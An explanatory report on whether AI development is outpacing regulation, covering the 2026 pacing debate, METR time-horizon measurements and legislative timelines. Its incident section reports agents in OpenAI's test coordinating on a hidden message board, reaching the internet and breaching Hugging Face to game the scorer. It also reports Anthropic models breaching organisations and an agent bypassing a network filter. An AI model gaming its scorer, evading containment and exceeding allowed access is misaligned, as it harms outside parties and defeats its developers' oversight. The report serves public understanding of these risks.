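# Whether AI Development Is Outpacing Regulation, and Who Has Authority to Set Its Pace

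## The dispute and its terms

In September 2026 the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) development became an open political dispute in the United States. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking the whole AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, publicly agreed. President Donald Trump disagreed when reporters asked him about it in Ireland the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

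Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, pointed out that these three companies build most of the leading models with which the United States is racing China. A limit would therefore mostly bind the companies whose leaders were asking for it. The two sides disagreed less about rules than about speed. Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary, though he named no rule he would support and blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings. Altman said that AI progress would stay rapid under the kind of pacing he had in mind, but that it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as AP reported in *The problem with slowing down AI*. The dispute was over whether anyone should deliberately give up speed for safety, and who would decide.

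### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei gave two reasons for writing his essay. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The second was that, two months earlier, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. AI agents are models equipped with software tools, and they work through a task step by step with little supervision. OpenAI had not told these agents to attack anyone outside the company.

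Two detailed accounts exist. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff wrote with a staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a specified weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a piece of hidden data, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products because it wanted to find out what they could do. An oversight in the test's design left some tasks with no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI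 model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, which they also used to reach the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents divided up the work by giving one another assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

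METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into marking an impossible task as passed. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they inferred from the published description of the test that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

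On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and responded to an attack by an autonomous AI system, but it did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm over activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An OpenAI team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant.

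Both accounts warrant some caution. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates under examination and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR stated that, except where marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. METR's remit did not cover the earlier behaviour in training or OpenAI's handling of the breach, so the fullest account of both is OpenAI's own.

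OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared what would happen if a more capable swarm behaved the same way. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, a forecast that neither investigation tested. The established facts are that a leading developer lost control of agents in its own test for days, and that another company noticed first. The two reports give no verdict on whether the remedy is better containment or slower development.

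### Three questions that public debate runs together

One question is whether rules lag behind AI capabilities. This is a question of fact, which anyone can approach by comparing the dates of new capabilities and new laws. Amodei had complained of such a lag in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

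Another question is who is able to set the pace of AI development, and who has the right to. The companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, and governments have legal powers that companies lack. But being able to set the pace does not give anyone the right to do so, and the obvious candidates all have a stake in the result. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) points out that the companies know most about their systems but have commercial interests in the rules, while governments can demand accountability but have national ambitions that lead them to favour speed. Former president Barack Obama wanted the public involved in the decision.

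Another question is whether the pace can be changed at all. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told AP that a slowdown was possible "in theory" but "highly unrealistic" given the cooperation it would need between companies and across borders. If she is right, much of the argument about who should decide has little practical importance.

Answering any one of these questions leaves the others open, and people in the dispute combine the answers in different ways. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but was unwilling to lose the American lead over China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI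 research. They considered a deliberate slowdown, then put forward a long list of other policies. A person can therefore accept that regulation lags behind AI and conclude that government should move faster.

Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected instead that under Amodei's plan "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would agree on the limits for everyone. That objection would apply even if a slowdown were easy to arrange. Wachter, by contrast, doubted that a coordinated slowdown would happen but named public measures that would promote one, such as holding companies liable for the risks of their technology or restricting the electricity and water that their data centres use.

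In his September essay, Amodei worried that safety research was falling behind capability, so his case for slowing down does not depend on slow legislatures either. A country that passed AI laws overnight would still have that problem, because the laws could only require safeguards that nobody had invented yet.

### Definitions

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train such models are frontier developers. A model drops out of this class as better ones appear, so legislators need a more stable criterion. They have often used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and several laws apply only above 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

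That number is easier to write into a statute than capability is, but it is only a proxy for capability. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws largely assume AI improves through more pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. By then, companies had also found that they could improve AI by letting a finished model do more computation while it works out an answer. A threshold on one input can miss progress that comes from another. That legal point is still valid, but Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" has held up less well, since in November 2026 Anthropic still regarded the pretraining of its next model as a step worth delaying.

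*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement. Writers also use the phrase loosely. In September, Amodei used it for a process that was already "starting to happen" across the industry, with people still very much involved. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which is the strict sense defined above. Much of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has arrived comes from people using the phrase in these two senses.

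*Regulatory lag* is the time between a new capability or harm and an enforceable rule that addresses it. Because the rule must be enforceable, neither a bill nor a voluntary promise ends the lag, even one as prominent as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. The starting point is less clear, because a capability may exist in a laboratory for months before anyone outside hears of it.

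A *pause* stops specified work for a time. A *slowdown* lowers the rate of work that continues. *Pacing* means deliberately controlling the rate of work, and can involve a pause or a slowdown. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a particular country, or in all countries, build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability. Under this definition, a pacing rule must specify a level of capability, a territory and a date. Most public calls for pacing do not specify all three. As late as December, the blogger thezvi opened *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by asking what pacing the frontier meant and what concrete steps it required.

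Whether something counts as a pause or a slowdown also depends on the scale considered. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same essay disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called this a pause, which is accurate for pretraining. Smaller research projects at the company continued, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so for Anthropic as a whole it was a slowdown. The industry may not have slowed at all.

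### Development, release and adoption

A rule about AI can apply at different stages of a model's life. *Development* covers the training and testing of a model inside a company. *Release* is the decision to let customers or the public use it. *Adoption* follows, as people and organisations start using the model in their work. A ceiling on training compute applies to development, a requirement to test every model before it goes on sale applies to release, and a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons applies to use after release.

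The US government's interventions in mid-2026 affected the release of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. By August, the White House also had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, counted that plan among the structures that might in effect slow the race, but noted that no formal agreement to slow down existed.

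Holding back a finished model, however, does not stop its maker from training the next one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore counts limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as pacing. It does not count longer safety testing before release, because capabilities grow just as fast inside the company. In the Hugging Face incident, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack, so a law requiring approval before public release would not have covered it. This is presumably why Amodei's November proposals would require companies to assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.

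The stages affect one another. Chinese developers learn from American models once these are public, for instance by training their own models on the outputs. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from. A rule on release in one country might therefore slow development in another. Adoption is less closely tied to the other stages. A hospital may take years to use a model that anyone can buy today, and a rule against using it there would protect patients without slowing any AI lab. People who complain that AI is moving too fast may mean development, release or adoption, and each calls for a different remedy.

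### Main events, July to December 2026

- 8–13 July: OpenAI's agents set up their message board and attacked Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.
- 23 July: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Frontier Act, a federal safety framework for the largest developers, according to an opinion article on Common Dreams.
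- Late July: employees of AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help build the means to pace development; Stanciuc counted 1,134 signatories.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR published their reports on the incident.
- 3 September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Common Dreams reported.
- 4 September: in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories asked frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify.
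- 12 September: Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agreed.
- 13 September: Trump played down the need for one, as AP reported.
- 29 September: Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 19 November: Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, according to UA.News.
- 24 November: Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported Jakub Pachocki's proposal to coordinate a slowdown by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.
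- 30 November: Amodei disclosed the training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans.
- Early December: Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, testified before Congress, thezvi noted in *AI #197*.

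## How much AI capability grows while a rule is being made

How much a regulatory delay matters depends on how far the technology moves in the meantime. A two-year delay would hardly matter for a rule about bridges. Working out how much it matters for AI requires the dates of actual laws and a measure of capability that has followed a regular trend for several years. The usual measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, typically 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

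### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They rated a task's difficulty by how long a person with the right skills takes to complete it, then looked for the difficulty above which a model fails more often than it succeeds.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them much the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. (To get a geometric mean of five times, multiply them together and take the fifth root; one very slow worker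 then has less effect than in an ordinary average.)

METR then equips a model with tools and has it attempt every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores. The last step is to fit a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, this is a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the time a human needs, the curve can be written as

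p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

The fit gives each model its own *a* and *b*. A larger *a* means a more able model, and a larger *b* means success falls faster as tasks get longer. The predicted chance of success is 50% when a = b·log₂ t, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b), which is always shorter.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of each kind of two-hour job. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new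 to the problem, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. A colleague familiar with the project would need less time.

### The readings since 2023

In January, METR (2026) updated the test to Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-measuring 14 models. Most of the figures below come from that update. The value for o1 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by Lee (2026), and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 appears both there and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

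| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
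| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, so its current chart differs somewhat from the January values, but the overall trend is the same.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. The January test had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. A few lucky or unlucky runs on such tasks can move the fitted curve a long way, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote that METR really means it when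 it calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

On 20 November, METR published a new test with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Because this figure is second-hand and based on a new set of tasks, it should be compared only roughly with results on the older ones.

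It does fit forecasters' record. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half her central guess within weeks. If a work week means 40 hours, the November reading is at the top of her range with a month left in the year.

### Which doubling time to use

METR's January data give three doubling times for the time horizon, depending on the year the fit starts. A fit starting in 2019 gives 196.5 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, or a little over four months, and starting in 2024 gives 89 days. People who quote different doubling times are therefore often quoting the same data. The shorter doubling times in the later fits suggest that growth sped up.

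How much it sped up is harder to say. METR gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the fit from 2023, but none for the fit from 2024, which covers the shortest period. The choice of tasks also matters. The same two fits gave 165 and 109 days on the older set. The new tasks lowered the scores of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR considered the new set better overall but acknowledged that it measures a slightly different quantity.

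Later estimates are close to the middle figure. A dashboard kept by the writer Dror Poleg lists later METR fits with doubling times of about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023. For the November test, Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Four months is the best supported rate for the recent past, and 89 days seems to be at the fast end of a noisy set of estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to METR's original chart, but Kwa and colleagues found seven months and noted only that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

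### Tests compared with real work

Critics of METR's chart mostly accept that the line goes up but dispute what it measures. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Real programmers have to coordinate with other people, conserve limited resources and live with their mistakes. METR's tasks involve little of this, as METR itself had noted. A biased sample would also distort the horizon more than the doubling time. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would stay the same.

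In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes the 50% threshold, arguing that a tool that fails half the time is of limited use and that reliability has always been generative AI's weak point. METR replies that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, from a lower level. That is true for METR's own tasks but less certain for real work, where there has been some evidence since this autumn.

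OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed actual research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

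Fitting a METR-style curve to those pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's rate, but the horizon is much shorter than a work week. On the same curve, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because they rest on only two bands of task length, and OpenAI's staff may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. But the slow growth at 80% agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues from the company's data that the real-world horizon at that success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest.

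METR's November test supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which works poorly where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. METR's curve is good evidence of fast growth in checkable technical work, but it doesn't show how fast AI is improving in general.

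### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 points, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Astra's score doesn't mean it is a third better than GPT-4, just as 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. Growth on the index is therefore measured in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

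Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November figures, gives a somewhat faster 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version. Marcus pointed out that Mythos, which alarmed people when it appeared on METR's chart, was not far off the existing trend by this broader measure.

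METR found a larger acceleration inside Anthropic. After its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) explains that this figure uses Anthropic's own version of the index, and that the models behind the acceleration include several the company has not released. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

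Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's serious reservations about the finding. Given all its uncertainties, METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement to an uncomfortable degree. A company that began behind the frontier can also speed up without the frontier itself speeding up. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that the 14-point trend, measured on public models, captures what the most advanced laboratories can already do.

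### How long recent laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

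The starting date is debatable, because the Commission's 2021 text had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one while considering the bill. Counted from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made such models a public concern, the lag was still 1,341 days, or more than three and a half years.

American states have been quicker. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, took 359 days from its introduction in January 2025 to its effective date of 1 January 2026. That figure understates the time California spent, because the legislature had been working on the subject since February 2024 and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator, SB 1047, that September. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. The governor signed it in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its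 introduction. Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier AI, in SB 315, so a developer may face several of these timelines at once.

China shows how quickly a government can regulate AI. Its internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. That was 126 days after the draft and less than nine months after ChatGPT's launch. The regulator could issue the measures without taking a bill through a legislature. The final version was narrower than the draft and applied only to services offered to the public in China.

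### Working out the growth

If a quantity doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) over *L* days. For SB 53, with L = 359 and T = 196.5, this is 2^1.83, or about 3.5. The table applies METR's slowest doubling time to each law and compares the result with the longest horizons METR had measured for models available at the start and end of the period. Lee puts GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds. The models of April 2021 were weaker, so the EU rows start below that.

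| Law | Period | Days | Growth at 196.5 days | Best horizon, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | April to August 2023 | 126 | 1.6 times | 3.5 minutes, unchanged |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 359 | 3.5 times | 40 minutes, 6 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 | about 670 | 11 times | 1 hour, a work week (November 2026) |
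| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | April 2021 to August 2025 | 1,564 | 250 times | under 30 seconds, 2 hours |
| EU AI Act, enforcement of those duties | April 2021 to August 2026 | 1,929 | 900 times | under 30 seconds, 16 hours |

Measured capability grew more than the slow rate predicts while the two American laws were being made, by about ninefold for California and perhaps fortyfold for New York. Progress since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average, so capability grew more during a year of lawmaking in 2025 than it did in 2021. Chinese regulators finished before any better model had appeared in METR's series. Because new models come out at irregular intervals, measured capability may not grow at all during months of delay, or it may double several times.

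Applying the same formula to the EU's 16-month postponement of its high-risk duties gives growth of about 5.6 times at the slow rate and 16 times with a four-month doubling time. But these duties concern fields such as hiring and credit, and progress on software tasks is a poor guide to how much better an AI has become at judging job applicants.

Congress has debated freezing state AI laws. If a freeze lasted three years (1,095 days), a time horizon that doubled every 196.5 days would grow by a factor of about 47 before any state could act again. With a doubling time of four months, it would double nine times and grow by a factor of about 500. With a doubling time of 89 days, the factor would be about 5,000. These results differ so much because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor.

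A past period of almost the same length suggests which figure is nearest. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR's measurement rose from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, a roughly 200-fold increase. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone means the increase could have been anywhere from 90-fold to 1,100-fold. So a factor of 47 would have been too low for those three years, and 5,000 too high.

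The calculation is not a forecast. If the starting point is a 40-hour task, roughly the latest reading, an increase of 47 times gives a task that would take one person about a year, 500 times gives a decade and 5,000 times gives a century. METR has no tasks of those lengths and could not time anyone on them. A task that would take one programmer a century may really be many shorter tasks that a team could divide up. A model that handles tasks 500 times as long is also not 500 times as useful or as dangerous.

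The formula also holds the growth rate fixed for three years, although METR's data suggest that the rate has changed in the past. Shortages of computing power or data, or a deliberate slowdown, could lower it, while AI that speeds up AI research could raise it. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

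The Epoch index gives a more modest estimate of AI progress during the same freeze. At 14 points a year, the index would rise 42 points in three years, about the same as the 41-point gap between 2023's GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. When the freeze ended, states would face AI about as far beyond Astra as Astra is beyond GPT-4. This estimate doesn't depend on exponential growth or on claims about century-long tasks, but it is still a lot of progress for a legislature to miss.

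### Whether slow adoption gives the law time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption behind all of this, that lawmakers have to keep up with capability. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Only the early part of this process moves as fast as the charts show. A product has to be reliable enough to use, and then its users have to retrain staff, change their procedures and work out who is to blame when it fails. They compare this to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity in factories because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

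In their view, most of AI's effects on society, good and bad, come when people adopt it. Places where mistakes would do the most harm, such as hospitals, tend to be the most cautious and to be regulated already. A law passed three years after a capability appears may therefore still arrive before that capability is widely used. Legislators who hurried would lose the chance to learn which harms are real.

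The US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms' AI use supports the argument. The share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, judging by figures for the same question in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would take more than two years to double. The time horizon quadruples in eight months if it doubles every four months. Almost four in five firms still answered no, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch.

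However, a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. A firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to agents, so use could deepen greatly while the share of firms using AI barely moved. OpenAI's data on real work, discussed earlier, still fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. An agent that succeeds half the time on a three-hour task needs someone to check its work, and checking slows adoption. The slow-adoption argument is strong for duties that concern the use of AI in hiring, lending or medicine, and it makes the EU's long timetable look less negligent than it does from the growth table alone.

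It is weakest for the companies that build AI, where adoption is very fast. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month, and that use at the 90th percentile cost $23,000. Agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day, up from 0.5, according to the Russian report. The people who make a new model can use it without approval from a hospital board or procurement office. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, the national average for firms is the wrong figure to look at.

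### Incidents before release

Another reply to the slow-adoption argument is that AI can cause harm without being adopted. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during an internal test that involved no customers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

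These cases show that a model can affect outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it, but it is less clear how far they undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The damage was small. Some of the models in Anthropic's tests were also available to customers, so the cause was how the company ran the tests, not the newness of a model. Better isolation might have prevented each incident, and a duty to isolate dangerous tests does not go out of date every four months. Breaking into another company's computers was illegal long before AI agents did it, though hacking law requires that a person intended it.

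But isolation gets harder as models improve. The agents in July found one way out, and a more capable model would probably find more. The precautions needed to satisfy a containment rule must change with every generation of models, even if the rule's wording stays the same for years. For risks of this kind, the relevant period begins when a model can first do the damage, even if it has not been released. METR found three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released.

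Many rules apply only once a model is released. China's 2023 measures leave out models that a company has not offered to the public. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. California's SB 53 applies earlier, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. It had already been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

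## Why regulation lags, and rules designed to keep up

Complaints that law moves too slowly for new technology long predate AI. In the late nineteenth century, the lawyer Brooks Adams told the US Supreme Court that old law did not fit the kind of competition railways had created, and that the law would have to adapt or eventually collapse. Larry Downes opened *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) with this case, as Selby recounts in *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption* (2010).

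*Even Chinese communists understand the fundamental law of disruption* (2011) quotes Downes's main principle that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". He had published an earlier version in a 1998 book on business strategy, which listed "social, political, and economic" systems but did not mention legal ones. Legal change has no agreed unit, so nobody can test the principle the way METR tests a doubling time. Selby notes that Downes favoured free markets and distrusted regulators. He wanted government to give people a few protections online and otherwise leave the internet alone.

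Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought the law should catch up instead. With two colleagues, Allenby and Herkert, he edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (2011), and scholars now use the subtitle as the name for this gap. Marchant argued that the gap was growing because computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially for decades, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower.

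One of Marchant's examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard in the same statute that told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. It was foreseeable that a revision would make the requirements absurd. Marchant's proposed remedies included faster rule-making, expiry dates, compulsory reviews and broad principles in place of detailed instructions. Much of what people now propose for AI is on his list.

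### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do to justify changing it. Once the harm is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge put it in a line quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it will resist control.

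AI has been hard for lawmakers to predict, and it becomes harder to regulate once it is in wide use. When the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, few people expected general-purpose models to matter so much. Companies have since built products and reorganised their staff around them. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and regulators cannot get back the copies that people make.

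The dilemma differs from the pacing problem because faster lawmaking would not solve it. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would still not know what to prohibit. Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can reverse easily. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he advised keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. They complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work.

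Frontier AI development goes against most of this advice, since a few companies train very large models in very large data centres. This concentration has one advantage for regulators, who need to find and inspect only a handful of developers, but it makes changing course more expensive after the money is spent.

### Why lawmakers and agencies are slow

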